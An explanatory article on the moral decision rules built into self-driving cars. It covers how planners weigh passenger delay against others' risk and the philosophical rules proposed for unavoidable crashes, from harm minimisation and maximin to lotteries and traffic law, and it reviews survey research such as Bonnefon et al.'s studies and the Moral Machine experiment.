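# Moral Decision Rules for Self-Driving Cars: The Ethical Debate and the Evidence Behind It

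## What moral decisions does a self-driving car make?

A self-driving car, or autonomous vehicle (AV), is a vehicle whose software does all the driving, at least within set areas and conditions. Any car on a public road puts people at some risk, and the way it moves affects how that risk is divided between its passengers and people outside. Developers therefore build moral decision rules into the car, whether or not they think of them that way. A moral decision rule is an instruction that determines whose interests count, and how much, when the car chooses how to move. A programmer may write the rule explicitly, or it may result from the software's settings.

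Human drivers face the same choices but mostly make them by instinct. Developers of self-driving cars have to fix the principles in advance, when there is time to think about them, according to bidt, a Bavarian research institute that studies digital change. The institute adds that one set of principles governs every car that runs the same software. A careless setting therefore endangers people wherever those cars drive, rather than only those near one careless driver.

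Philosophers, psychologists, engineers and lawyers have argued about these rules for more than a decade. Much of the argument began with imagined crashes, when hardly any driverless cars carried passengers.

### Where driverless cars operate

In late 2026, the public can order a driverless car in many American cities and in Shenzhen and Dubai. Waymo, the self-driving subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, operates in 15 US cities, as Paoletto reported in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026). Aguilar Prieto counted 13 operating areas the same day in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026). The service is still growing. In October, Waymo announced in *From the road* (2026) that anyone in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa could now hail a ride.

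Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, used data from the state's utilities regulator and found 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, roughly 357,000 a week. The cars had no passenger for nearly half of their miles. An empty car has nobody inside to protect, so the conflict between passengers and people outside the car, which is central to many imagined crashes, does not arise.

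Most of this driving now takes place on ordinary streets, among pedestrians and cyclists. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on November 11, after some repeatedly drove into active construction zones. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the company then stopped freeway rides in all its markets.

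Other companies run smaller American services. Robocab Radar's *Driverless taxis in Los Angeles* (2026), a page on a site that tracks such services, lists Zoox and Motional alongside Waymo as offering paid driverless rides in Las Vegas. Outside the United States, the Chinese internet company Baidu runs Apollo Go, which was in 30 cities by October, including test sites, according to 杨's *百度Q3财报* (2026), a news report on Baidu's quarterly results. Apollo Go carries passengers in fully driverless cars in Shenzhen and Dubai and is running trials in London and Hong Kong. Tesla's widely sold "Full Self-Driving" option, by contrast, still needs a driver's constant supervision, according to 설's *美 웨이모는 도쿄·中바이두는 런던…韓 자율주행 어디까지 왔나* (2026), a Korean survey of the industry.

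### From sensors to steering

The software works in a loop. The car detects its surroundings, a program calculates possible solutions and picks the best, the car carries it out, and the process starts again (Holstein, 2018, *Ethical and Social Aspects of Self-Driving Cars*). Engineers commonly divide this work into four stages.

The first is perception. Software combines data from cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) with maps and satellite positioning to list the type, position and speed of nearby objects. These sources can conflict. Holstein imagined a car in heavy weather whose navigation system shows a street ahead and whose radar shows a clear road, while the camera shows an obstacle. Engineers have to decide beforehand how far to trust each source. If the car brakes for every doubtful signal, the driver behind may run into it, but if it ignores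 doubtful signals, it may hit a person. Holstein also asked whether a manufacturer may fit a cheaper sensor when that makes errors more likely, a moral question that someone answers long before the car is on the road.

The software then predicts what every moving object nearby will do over the next few seconds. For a pedestrian at the kerb, it estimates how likely they are to wait, step out or turn away. These estimates are never certain, and they also depend on what the car itself does, since people react to an approaching vehicle.

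The software then generates possible trajectories, each a path and the speed along it over the next few seconds. For example, the car could stay in its lane at the same speed, stay in its lane and slow down, or move half a metre to the left. The software discards any trajectory that the tyres and brakes could not achieve.

Last, a part of the software called the planner picks one trajectory. In many designs, it scores each candidate with a formula called a cost function and picks the one with the lowest score. The score typically rises with delay, harsh braking or steering, closeness to other people, and traffic violations. The car follows the chosen trajectory for a fraction of a second before the planner chooses again.

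Some systems don't separate these stages. 설 contrasts older modular designs, in which engineers develop perception, decision and control separately, with "end-to-end" designs, in which a single AI system turns sensor data into driving. An end-to-end system also trades delay against danger, though engineers may never have expressed that trade-off as a number.

Choosing a car's speed means weighing the passenger's time against the safety of people outside the car. On a 200-metre street with parked cars on both sides, the trip takes about 14 seconds at 50 km/h and 24 seconds at 30 km/h. If a child steps out 12 metres ahead, and the car takes half a second to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared, a car travelling at 30 km/h stops after about 9 metres. At 50 km/h it would need nearly 21 metres to stop, so it hits the child at about 40 km/h. The slower speed adds about ten seconds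 to every trip, but protects a child only on the rare trip when one steps out. Whoever sets the speed therefore decides how much of the passenger's time a small reduction in the child's danger is worth.

Comfort involves a similar trade-off. If the planner penalises sharp braking heavily, the car will slow down less for a pedestrian who only might step out, which gives the passenger a smoother ride but leaves the pedestrian a smaller safety margin. Interests do not always conflict, since gentle, early braking suits the passenger, the pedestrian and the driver behind. When they do conflict, no setting is neutral. A planner that gave no weight to delay would have little reason to move the car at all, and any weight above zero trades some of somebody's safety for less delay.

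### Crashes, everyday risk and broken rules

A self-driving car makes three kinds of moral decisions: whom to endanger when a crash is unavoidable, how to divide small risks in normal driving, and when to break a traffic rule. They differ in how often they occur and in how much anyone can know when making them.

Unavoidable crashes have had most of the attention. In the standard example, which Holstein retells, a group of people suddenly blocks the street and the car is going too fast to stop. It can either carry on and kill the group or swerve onto the pavement and kill an uninvolved pedestrian. In one variant, a concrete wall replaces the pedestrian, so swerving kills the passenger. In others, the single victim is a child, a relative or a dictator. A crash dilemma is a situation like these, in which every available movement harms someone and the choice determines whom.

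Holstein, Dodig-Crnkovic and Pelliccione (2021), in *Steps Towards Real-world Ethics for Self-driving Cars*, consider this story a poor guide to engineering. It assumes that the car knows the exact result of each movement, but in traffic neither the car's path nor the pedestrians' reactions are certain. It also assumes that the sensors can reliably tell one sort of person from another. Finally, it leaves out the time before the emergency, when a well-designed car should have adjusted its driving to the conditions. On the street with the parked cars, for example, a car travelling at 30 km/h would face no dilemma.

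These objections show that clean dilemmas are rare and artificial, but developers still have to decide what the car does when braking is not enough. Even "brake hard and stay in the lane" is a moral choice, because it means the car will hit whoever is in the lane.

A self-driving car constantly divides risk among road users in everyday driving. In an example from bidt, a car moves closer to a cyclist, which raises both the probability of a collision and the harm the cyclist can expect if one happens. Risk here means the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm expected from it. Suppose the car is overtaking a cyclist on its right while a lorry drives alongside on its left. Giving the cyclist more room leaves less room between the car and the lorry. The table illustrates this with invented numbers. Probabilities are per ten million manoeuvres, and harm is in arbitrary units, with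 10 for a cyclist whom the car hits and 2 for a passenger whose car touches the lorry.

| Movement | Risk to cyclist | Risk to passenger | Total risk | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtake midway between the two | 4 × 10 = 40 | 4 × 2 = 8 | 48 | none |
| Overtake closer to the lorry | 2 × 10 = 20 | 12 × 2 = 24 | 44 | none |
| Stay behind the cyclist | close to 0 | close to 0 | close to 0 | 10 seconds |

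Moving towards the lorry halves the cyclist's risk and lowers the total risk, but triples the passenger's. Someone who cares only about the total will approve, but someone who believes a taxi company owes special care to its paying passengers may not. Others will ask why the car is overtaking at all. Such choices attract little notice because any one of them is unlikely to harm anyone, but the risks add up across a fleet. If a setting added a one-in-a-million chance of hitting a cyclist each time a car overtook, and every Waymo ride in California included one such manoeuvre, the setting would cause about 19 extra collisions a year at September's rate of 357,000 rides a week.

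Developers also have to decide when a car may break traffic laws, which already balance the interests of road users. For example, a delivery van may block the lane where a solid line forbids crossing to the other side. A car that always follows the law would wait until the van leaves, holding up everyone behind it. Or an ambulance may come up behind a car at a red light, where the car can make room only by edging over the stop line. Most people would want the car to move in both cases. But pedestrians and other drivers plan their movements on the assumption that traffic follows the rules, so each exception makes the car harder for them to predict.

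When a self-driving car breaks a traffic rule, that does not prove that anyone decided to allow it. Paoletto reports that three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, and that another tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic on Highway 280. Waymo says the construction-zone incidents involved no injuries or collisions. A car can enter a closed lane because its settings allow it or because its perception software failed to recognise the closure. Only the first would be a moral decision about the rule, but choosing to put cars on that road with software that might fail is also a moral decision.

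### The trolley problem and the ethical traditions

The crash dilemma comes from the trolley problem, a family of thought experiments in moral philosophy. In 1967 the English philosopher Philippa Foot described the driver of a runaway tram who can only steer from one track to another, with five men working on the first and one on the second. Judith Jarvis Thomson, who named the problem in 1976, and others after her added more cases. In the best known of these, the only way to save the five is to push a heavy man off a footbridge into the trolley's path. Most people accept steering towards the one man but reject the push, although each act kills one person and saves five. Philosophers used these cases to look for the principle behind that difference. With self-driving cars, the dilemma becomes a practical design question, and the choice passes from someone at the scene to a programmer who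 works months or years ahead, for many possible emergencies, without knowing who will be in them.

Most arguments about what that programmer should do come from three ethical traditions. Consequentialists judge an action by its results, and utilitarians, the most familiar kind, favour whatever produces the greatest total benefit or the least total harm. Deontologists hold that people have duties and rights that limit what anyone may do to them, even to get a better result. Virtue ethicists ask what a person of good character would do, and on the road such a person might be patient and considerate.

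### What people prefer, what they do and what is right

Surveys can discover which rules people prefer, but people may prefer a rule that isn't justified. A justification is a reason why a rule is acceptable, including to those who lose by it. For example, most passengers might prefer a car that squeezes past cyclists to save time, but the cyclists would still have a fair complaint.

Holstein and colleagues use this distinction to criticize the Moral Machine, an online experiment that put car versions of the trolley problem to the public. They argue that the answers are no basis for designing cars. One reason they give is that cars should not imitate people, since human drivers cause most accidents. But participants were asked what the car should do, and a bad driver may still have good moral judgment. Their stronger reason is that laws on fundamental rights forbid choosing between people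 by age or gender, and majority support does not make such a choice lawful or fair.

Evidence about people's preferences includes both stated preferences, which are what people say should be done when asked in a questionnaire or interview, and observed behaviour, which is what a person or vehicle does in a simulator or on a road. In surveys, about 90 percent of respondents say they would divert the trolley. In 2017 a group led by Michael Stevens, who makes science videos, put seven people one at a time in what the participants believed was a real railway switching station and showed them footage of a train heading for five workers. Five of the seven did not pull the lever. The participants were not a random sample, but if 90 percent of people would really pull the lever, five or more out of seven would fail to pull it less than once in 5,000 tries.

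Behaviour is not necessarily the better guide to what a car should do. The people who froze at the lever may have wished afterwards that they had pulled it, and if most drivers pass cyclists too closely, a car that copies them will do the same.

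## Which moral rules have been proposed for crashes?

Philosophers, engineers and lawyers have proposed several rules for a car that may be unable to spare everyone. In many emergencies the rules lead to the same movement, so they are easier to compare using an example where they lead to different ones.

In a hypothetical case, a car is carrying one occupant when a pedestrian steps out against the signal. A cyclist is riding lawfully on the right, and a barrier runs along the left. The car can brake in a straight line, swerve left into the barrier (where it may still clip the pedestrian), or swerve right towards the cyclist. The table gives invented probabilities of death.

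| Movement | Occupant | Pedestrian | Cyclist | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake straight | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.41 |
| Swerve left | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.32 |
| Swerve right | 0.02 | 0 | 0.26 | 0.28 |

The sum is the expected number of deaths in an emergency of this kind. Real software would have only rough estimates of these figures, and it would also have to account for injuries.

### Minimising total harm

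The simplest rule is to choose the movement with the least expected harm, which here means swerving right. Goodall (2014), in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, wrote it as a formula:

f(X) = Σ s(x) · P(x | X)

X is the set of possible outcomes of one movement, and x is a single outcome. The software multiplies the severity of each outcome, s(x), by its probability given that movement, P(x | X), and adds up the results.

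In Goodall's example, a car is on a two-lane bridge when an oncoming bus veers into its lane. The car can drive off the bridge, hit the bus head-on or try to squeeze past on the right. Squeezing past avoids a crash if the bus corrects its course, which is unlikely. If the bus doesn't, the collision is worse than hitting it head-on. Estimating the probabilities in time is a hard engineering problem, and judging severity is a hard moral one because someone has to put death, injury and property damage on one scale.

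Weighing all harms on a single scale can give absurd results. Kauppinen, in *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?*, imagines a driver who must risk either permanently damaging a cyclist's arm or setting off a rock slide that destroys a thousand parked cars. If the total damage to the cars counts for more than the injury, the formula favours hitting the cyclist. Kauppinen proposes ignoring harms that are minor compared with the gravest one at stake. A car could do this by sorting harms into about five classes. It would first minimise the chance of killing anyone, then of permanently disabling anyone, and so on down to damaging property.

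The best argument for the rule starts from people who don't yet know their place in the accident. Someone equally likely to be the occupant, the pedestrian or the cyclist has a 9.3 percent risk of death if the car swerves right, 10.7 percent if it swerves left and 13.7 percent if it brakes. This person would choose for the car to swerve right, which is also the movement that saves the most lives. The argument is weaker for people who are always in the same position. Someone who cycles everywhere may often be in the path of a swerve but never inside a self-driving car.

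The rule also penalises people who protect themselves. *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Evans, de Moura and colleagues, 2020) discusses Goodall's example of a car that has to hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom wears a helmet. The helmeted rider is more likely to survive, so a harm-minimising car hits that rider. The same thing can happen in the three-way example. Suppose the cyclist's figure of 0.26 assumes a helmet and would be 0.40 without one. Without the helmet, the total for swerving right would be 0.42, and the car would swerve left instead. Wearing the helmet therefore raises the cyclist's risk from 0 to 0.26.

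Evans and colleagues worry that if cars chose to hit riders with helmets, riders would stop wearing them, which would make the roads more dangerous. If the car hit the rider without a helmet instead, it would seem to be punishing people for breaking the law. Evans and colleagues suggest that designers might leave helmets out of the calculation. Hitting helmeted riders would probably have little effect on riders' habits, since a helmet helps in every ordinary fall and very few riders will ever meet a car that has to choose between two of them. But even if nobody changed their habits, the rider with the helmet could object that the car hit them because they had been careful, and that unfairness is harder to answer.

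### Protecting the occupants

A car that protects its occupant no matter what happens to others brakes in a straight line, which leaves the occupant with a 1 percent risk. Swerving right would raise that risk to 2 percent and cut the highest risk to anyone outside the car from 40 to 26 percent, but a strict version of this rule gives no weight to people outside.

Few philosophers defend the strict version, but some defend giving passengers some priority. Evans and colleagues point out that passengers may see the car as acting on their behalf and expect it to favour them as an agent favours a client. Another argument for priority concerns adoption. Berkey (2020), in *Autonomous Vehicles, Business Ethics, and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic*, notes that writers on the subject widely expect self-driving cars to reduce deaths and injuries significantly. If they are right, and people refuse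 to ride in cars that might sacrifice them, a rule that looks impartial could lead to more deaths by keeping human drivers on the road. How many people would refuse is a question for research on buyers.

Kauppinen replies that it matters who makes the choice. Suppose a careful driver's car goes out of control, and the driver can either hit a sunbather in a park or steer into a ravine. It may be too much to require that driver to die. But the programmer of a self-driving car isn't risking their own life, and owes as much to the sunbather as to the occupant. The rule is also less demanding for the occupant than it seems, because someone who gets into the car accepts a tiny chance of dying in a rare accident, whereas the driver at the ravine faces near-certain death.

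Protecting occupants can also defeat its own purpose. Each buyer gains a little from a car that favours its occupants, but if everyone buys one, everyone is in more danger when outside a car.

Evans and colleagues designed two compromises. Both rank road users by features that the designers choose, such as age or vulnerability. They also use a cut-off for severe collisions, typically the change in speed at which one person in ten suffers a serious injury. Under "threshold egoism", the car protects its occupants unless that would put someone ranked above them in severe danger. Under "risk-averse altruism", it protects the highest-ranked person unless that would put the occupants in severe danger.

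One simulation compared an "altruistic" car, which favoured the pedestrian, with an "egoistic" car, which favoured its occupants. Each had to hit another vehicle, a young pedestrian or a wall. At 54 km/h all three collisions were severe. The altruistic car hit the pedestrian, because hitting the wall would have endangered its occupants too much, and the egoistic car hit the wall. At 27 km/h hitting the wall or the pedestrian was no longer severe, and the altruistic car hit the wall while the egoistic car hit the pedestrian. Each car stops protecting the people it favours once the danger to the others becomes severe, so the names are misleading at high speed, where most deaths would occur.

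### Protecting whoever is worst off

Derek Leben, a philosopher then at the University of Pittsburgh, proposed a different rule, called maximin, in *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (2017). Under this rule, the car chooses the movement that leaves the worst-affected person best off. In the example, the highest risk to any one person is 0.40 if the car brakes, 0.26 if it swerves right and 0.20 if it swerves left. The car therefore swerves left, even though this would kill slightly more people on average than swerving right.

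The idea comes from the American philosopher John Rawls, who asked in 1971 what rules people would accept behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own position in society. Rawls thought they would choose rules that protected them in case they held the worst position. In *Ethics for Robots*, Leben gives another reason to start from agreement. He argues that moral theories are attempts to solve the problem of cooperation among self-interested beings, and that engineers should work on that problem directly instead of copying human moral psychology.

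The philosophy blog Philosophical Disquisitions, in *How to Build and Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars* (2017), describes Leben's procedure. The software estimates each person's probability of survival for each movement the car could make, then picks the movement whose lowest probability is highest. If two movements tie, it compares their next-lowest probabilities, and if they tie all the way down, it chooses at random.

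In the blog's example, four pedestrians stumble in front of a car with one passenger. Each pedestrian has a 5 percent chance of survival if the car brakes, and the passenger has a 1 percent chance if it swerves into a wall. Under maximin the car brakes, and about 3.8 people die on average instead of about one. If the two survival chances were swapped, the car would swerve.

Leben tells people who find this result wrong that every moral rule gives some strange results when followed consistently, and that people who really did not know which of the five they would be might accept this one. The second answer is doubtful, because someone with an equal chance of being any of the five would have a 76 percent risk of death if the car brakes and a 21 percent risk if it swerves. The economist John Harsanyi objected to Rawls in a similar way in 1975, arguing that people behind the veil should choose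 the option with the best average outcome. Rawls replied that they would have no grounds for assigning probabilities to the positions. That may be reasonable for a whole society, but here we know there are one passenger and four pedestrians. Leben assumes maximin without trying to defend Rawls's whole theory, so someone who sides with Harsanyi has little reason to accept the algorithm.

Maximin also favours people who are badly protected. Suppose the occupant in the three-way example doesn't wear a seat belt, which raises the risk of swerving left from 0.20 to 0.30. The car now swerves right, where the worst risk is 0.26, and endangers the cyclist. Leben replies that such emergencies are rare and that protecting oneself helps in all other emergencies. This is a good answer to the worry about incentives, as it was with helmets, but it doesn't justify endangering the cyclist because the occupant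 wore no seat belt.

Leben allows the algorithm to consider more than survival and weight people by the healthy years they have left, a measure that health services already use. The car would then need health data about everyone nearby, and in some countries the weighting would conflict with legal bans on using personal features.

### Giving everyone a chance

Each rule so far always chooses the same movement in the same situation, so whoever is in the way always bears the risk. Some philosophers think fairness requires giving each person a chance of being saved. In 1977 the American philosopher John Taurek imagined having enough of a drug to save either one person who needs all of it or five who each need a fifth. Taurek would toss a coin, so that all six had an even chance. He reasoned that no one suffers the five deaths combined, and that the single person would lose as much as any of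 the five.

In *Recognize Everyone's Interests*, Scharding (2020) compares two rules for cars, "kill fewer people" and "protect passengers", with two others, "equal concern for survival" and "recognize everyone's interests".

Choosing each of the three movements a third of the time does not give the three people equal risks. The pedestrian's risk is 17 percent, the cyclist's 9 percent and the occupant's 8 percent. To equalise them, the car would have to swerve left 48 percent of the time, swerve right 40 percent and brake straight 12 percent. Everyone would then face a risk of about 10.5 percent, far below the 20 percent that the occupant faces under maximin. A lottery can therefore give the worst-off person a lower risk than any single movement can.

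But the risk is equal only until the software makes the draw. The car then makes one of the three movements, and one person faces most of the danger. The lottery also leads to about three more deaths per hundred emergencies than always swerving right, and it sometimes has the car brake straight, the movement with the most expected deaths. A defender of the lottery can accept the extra deaths for the sake of fairness, or can use chance more sparingly. Leben leaves the choice to chance only when the other comparisons end in a tie. Kauppinen suggests a weighted draw, in which people with a stronger claim to protection get better odds. Software could easily do this in an emergency, though a human driver could not.

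### Putting the risk on those who created it

Minimizing total harm, maximin and an equal lottery all treat the pedestrian who ignored the signal the same as the cyclist who did nothing wrong. Kauppinen uses a pair of cases to argue that this is a mistake.

In the first case, three students racing each other home from a party jump over a wall without looking and land in front of a truck. The driver can hit them or steer onto the footpath and hit a man walking back to work. In the second, misleading signs send three marathon runners off the closed course, and they jump over a barrier into the path of a car. Again, the driver can hit the three or steer into one man on foot. Although the numbers are the same, Kauppinen holds that the driver should spare the man in the first case and the runners in the second. The students risked other people's safety, while the runners could not have known they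 were in traffic.

On this account, people who become liable to harm lose their right not to suffer it. They become liable if they acted voluntarily, were in a position to know that their action might create a dangerous situation, and could have done something else without unreasonable sacrifice. Liability comes in degrees, and it does not mean that they deserve to be hurt. Kauppinen defends the account with a test from the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who asks whether anyone could reasonably reject a principle. The students have only a weak objection to bearing the risk that their racing created, because they could easily have avoided it, while the man on the footpath has a strong one.

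Kauppinen gives no formula, and the idea of responsibility does not determine how much weight the pedestrian's risk should get. A simple numerical version, not Kauppinen's own, would forbid endangering the uninvolved cyclist and halve the weight of the pedestrian's risk. Braking then scores 0.01 + 0.20 = 0.21 and swerving left scores 0.20 + 0.06 = 0.26, so the car brakes. If the pedestrian's risk counted for more than about 68 percent of its full weight, the car would swerve left instead.

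More seriously, the rule depends on facts the car cannot know. The pedestrian may have seen the red signal and crossed anyway, but the signal may also have been broken, or the pedestrian may have been a young child or someone running from an attacker. The camera might record much the same image in each case. Kauppinen's principle favours braking if the pedestrian was reckless, but swerving left if the pedestrian was blameless, because swerving then leaves the least risk to people who are not responsible for the danger.

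Kauppinen accepts this objection. People make such judgments every day, often from subtle cues, and Kauppinen doubts that cars will be able to do so soon. Since people misjudge each other too, Kauppinen would require self-driving cars to come close to human performance before they are put on the road. One option is to tolerate some unjust harm if these cases are rare and the cars save many lives overall. Another is to have human drivers take over in crowded areas, even if that means more accidents in total, though driverless taxis have nobody aboard who could do this.

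A car could take one kind of responsibility into account without knowing what anyone was thinking. Kauppinen argues that even a careful user of a self-driving car bears a little responsibility, because they chose to travel in a way that might endanger others. If the car goes out of control through nobody's fault, and must either hit a sunbather or drive its user into a ravine, the user should therefore bear more of the risk. Because the user's responsibility is slight, Kauppinen suggests a lottery with perhaps a four-in-five chance of endangering the user, and otherwise the sunbather.

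The German philosophers Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin argue that a user whose car crashes has done nothing that other users haven't done, and was merely unlucky. Kauppinen answers that bad luck may remove blame, but it doesn't make it fair to shift the harm to a bystander. But the user in the example owns and maintains the car, so it is less clear how far the argument extends to a taxi passenger.

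### Following traffic law

Traffic law offers a way to take responsibility into account without knowing what people were thinking, because it assigns right of way by publicly visible facts, such as the colour of a signal. In a 2016 article that Evans and colleagues cite, the legal scholar Bryan Casey urged roboticists to "stop worrying and love the law".

The law also imposes a duty of care, an obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid injuring others. In the example, the car owes that duty even to a pedestrian who crosses illegally, so it has to brake as hard as it can. But it owes the same duty to the cyclist, who has every right to be there, so it may not swerve right. Reasonable care does not normally require people to put their own lives in serious danger, so the car need not swerve left either and can brake in a straight line.

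This approach makes cars predictable. A cyclist who follows the rules can trust that no car will swerve into them to save someone else. Designers also need fewer estimates of who would die.

Goodall objects that no list of rules covers every case. Goodall adapted Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to injure a human or let one come to harm. Taken literally, that law would forbid a car to brake hard, since that can cause whiplash, or even to leave the driveway. Engineers can keep adding exceptions, but new roads and freak accidents will keep producing cases they didn't foresee. A traffic code has the same weakness, since a ban on crossing a solid line would stop a car from steering around a child into an empty lane.

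Defenders can reply that a duty of care is more flexible than a list. Evans and colleagues also give it priority over the details of the code, so the car in their model may break a traffic rule to avoid harming someone. But applying a flexible duty again requires numbers. If a swerve to the left added only one percentage point to the occupant's risk and cut the pedestrian's by 28 points, many people would call it unreasonable not to swerve. If it added 19 points, as in the example, they might disagree. The designer has to set a limit on the occupant's added risk, and the phrase "reasonable care" doesn't specify one.

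### Combining the rules

A programmer may find several of these rules plausible without being sure of any. Vikram Bhargava and Tae Wan Kim discussed this problem, called moral uncertainty, in a 2017 chapter on self-driving cars. The programmer could follow the rule that seems most likely to be right, or score each movement under every rule and weight the scores by their confidence in each rule. The table shows the second method with invented confidence levels. Lower scores are better. The responsibility rule used here counts the pedestrian's risk at half but does not forbid endangering the cyclist.

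| Rule | Confidence | Brake straight | Swerve left | Swerve right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total harm | 40% | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| Maximin | 30% | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Responsibility | 30% | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Weighted average | | 0.347 | 0.266 | 0.274 |

The car swerves left, although swerving right is best under the rule with the most support. This method considers what counts against each movement under every rule, so it can choose a movement that is tolerable under all of them over one that is best under a single rule.

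It also assumes that a score under one rule is worth the same as an equal score under another. Nobody has a common unit for comparing how bad a death is under total harm with how bad a worst case is under maximin. If the programmer halves the maximin scores, swerving right wins by 0.235 to 0.236. Absolute bans are also a problem, because if one rule treats endangering the cyclist as infinitely bad, even the slightest confidence in that rule decides the choice.

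Poszler, Geisslinger and Lütge, in *A five-step ethical decision-making model for self-driving vehicles*, combine rules in sequence instead. The car first identifies its possible trajectories and their consequences. If everyone's safety is within set limits, it also considers matters such as comfort, but in a hazardous situation it considers only risk. It then discards any trajectory that would expose anyone to more than the maximum allowed risk. Next, it gives more weight to more vulnerable people, ranking pedestrians above cyclists and cyclists above people in vehicles. Finally, it balances the total risk against how unequally that risk is distributed.

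Suppose the maximum is 0.30, which excludes braking straight. If the pedestrian's risk counts 1.5 times and the cyclist's 1.25 times, the weighted total is 0.38 for swerving left and 0.345 for right. Inequality, measured simply as the gap between the highest and lowest individual risk, is 0.20 for left and 0.325 for right. The car swerves left if inequality and the total count equally, but right if inequality counts less than about 28 percent as much as the total. Poszler and colleagues leave the choice of such values to further research.

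## What do people say the car should do?

Most rules for crashes leave some choices to the designer, such as how much extra risk an occupant should accept to protect a pedestrian. One way to make these choices is to ask the public. Psychologists have done so since 2015, mostly with online questionnaires that describe a crash dilemma and offer two options.

### The car people approve of and the car they would buy

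Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) ran six surveys in the United States for *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, which *Science* published in 2016. About 1,900 people took part for 25 cents each through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

In the first survey, 76 percent of 182 respondents said it would be more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. They also rated how cars should be programmed, on a scale from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimise the number of casualties). The median answer was 85, compared with 70 when they rated how manufacturers would program cars.

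The second survey varied the number of pedestrians between 1 and 100. Only 23 percent of respondents approved of sacrificing the passenger to save one pedestrian, but approval rose with the number of lives saved until it was about as high as in the first survey.

In the third survey, some respondents imagined a relative in the car with them. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025), which put the same questions to AI systems, reproduces one version of the scenario. You and a family member are driving across a bridge when 20 pedestrians appear ahead. The car can kill them, or it can hit a barrier and plunge into the river with both of you inside. On average, these respondents still rated the sacrifice as moral. But they gave a median rating of 19 out of 100 for how likely they were to buy a car that would sacrifice them, compared with 50 for a car that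 protected its passengers.

In the fourth survey, respondents divided 100 points among several algorithms, first by how moral each one was, then by how comfortable they were with other people's cars using it, and finally by how likely they were to buy it. The algorithm that killed its own passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality and 50 for use in other people's cars, but only 33 for how likely respondents were to buy it.

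Bonnefon and colleagues call this pattern a social dilemma, a situation in which each person gains by making a choice that leaves everyone worse off if all make it. A hypothetical town of a million people, who all ride and walk equally often, illustrates the problem. Once a year, a car there has to kill either its one occupant or ten pedestrians. If every car protects its occupant, ten people die, so each resident's risk is 10 in a million. If every car minimises deaths, the risk is 1 in a million. A resident can remove that risk by buying a car that protects its occupant while everyone else's car minimises deaths. If everyone else already has a protective car, a resident who buys one that minimises deaths raises their own risk from 10 to 11 in a million. Each resident is therefore safer buying the protective car whatever the others do, but everyone's risk is ten times higher if all buy it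 than if nobody does.

The example assumes that everyone walks as much as they ride. Someone who never walks is safest when all cars protect their occupants, so that person has a conflict of interest with pedestrians rather than a dilemma.

Governments often solve social dilemmas by making the cooperative choice compulsory, as some do with vaccination before children start school, but respondents disliked that solution for self-driving cars. In the fifth survey, they rated the morality of self-sacrifice to save pedestrians at a median of 70, whether a human driver or an algorithm made the choice. They were more willing to see the law require it of algorithms than of people, but average support stayed below the midpoint of the scale even when an algorithm could save ten lives. In the sixth survey, respondents' median likelihood of considering buying a self-driving car was 59 without such a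 law and 21 with it.

Bonnefon and colleagues concluded that such a law could increase deaths by putting people off self-driving cars. Whether it would depends on how many lives the law would save in crash dilemmas and how many buyers it would put off, and the surveys measured neither. Suppose self-driving cars would save 10,000 lives a year if everyone used them, and the law would save another 100 in crash dilemmas. The law would then cause more deaths than it prevented if it put off more than about one buyer in a hundred. Crash dilemmas are rare, so the argument is plausible, but we can't tell from lower questionnaire ratings how many people would actually refuse to buy. The researchers also warned that they had measured opinion at the beginning of a new public issue. They asked about buying a car, whereas a passenger in a driverless taxi buys a ride and the company chooses the settings.

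People may also object to a machine making the decision at all. In *Permissibility, Moral Emotions, and Perceived Moral Agency in Autonomous Driving Dilemmas* (Dong, You and Li, 2025), 254 people judged a dilemma that could sacrifice a pedestrian, and 269 judged one that could sacrifice the driver. Both groups responded as outside observers and preferred to leave the decision to a human driver rather than to AI.

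Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the answers from the American surveys in *A Study of Common Principles for Decision-Making in Moral Dilemmas*. They derived three principles: protecting law-abiding people, protecting the majority and protecting children. The order of priority depends on the situation. Respondents' age and gender had little influence on their decisions, though men and younger people were keener to buy a self-driving car. Because the reanalysis used the same respondents' answers, it does not independently confirm the original findings.

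### The Moral Machine

A normal survey can test only a few preferences at a time. For *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) wanted to test nine at once and compare them across countries, which takes far more answers. They built a game-like website and launched it in June 2016. By December 2017, 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories had made 39.61 million decisions.

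In every scenario, a self-driving car's brakes fail and the user chooses who dies by clicking on one of two pictures. For example, the car can stay on course and kill two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal, or it can swerve and kill the man, woman and boy riding in it. The website presents every outcome as certain.

A session had 13 scenarios, built from a set of 20 characters that included a baby, a pregnant woman, a doctor, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat. One scenario was completely random. The other 12 tested six attributes twice each: species, number, age, fitness, social status and gender. To test age, the software drew between one and five pairs of characters, each with a younger and an older person of the same gender, and put all the younger ones on one side. To test number, it placed identical groups on both sides and gave one side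 up to four extra characters.

The software then randomly varied which group would die if the car stayed on course, whether one of the groups was inside the car, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally, illegally or at a crossing without signals. These options multiply the number of scenarios by 2 × 3 × 3 = 18, turning about 1.4 million combinations of characters into roughly 26 million scenarios, according to Awad and colleagues.

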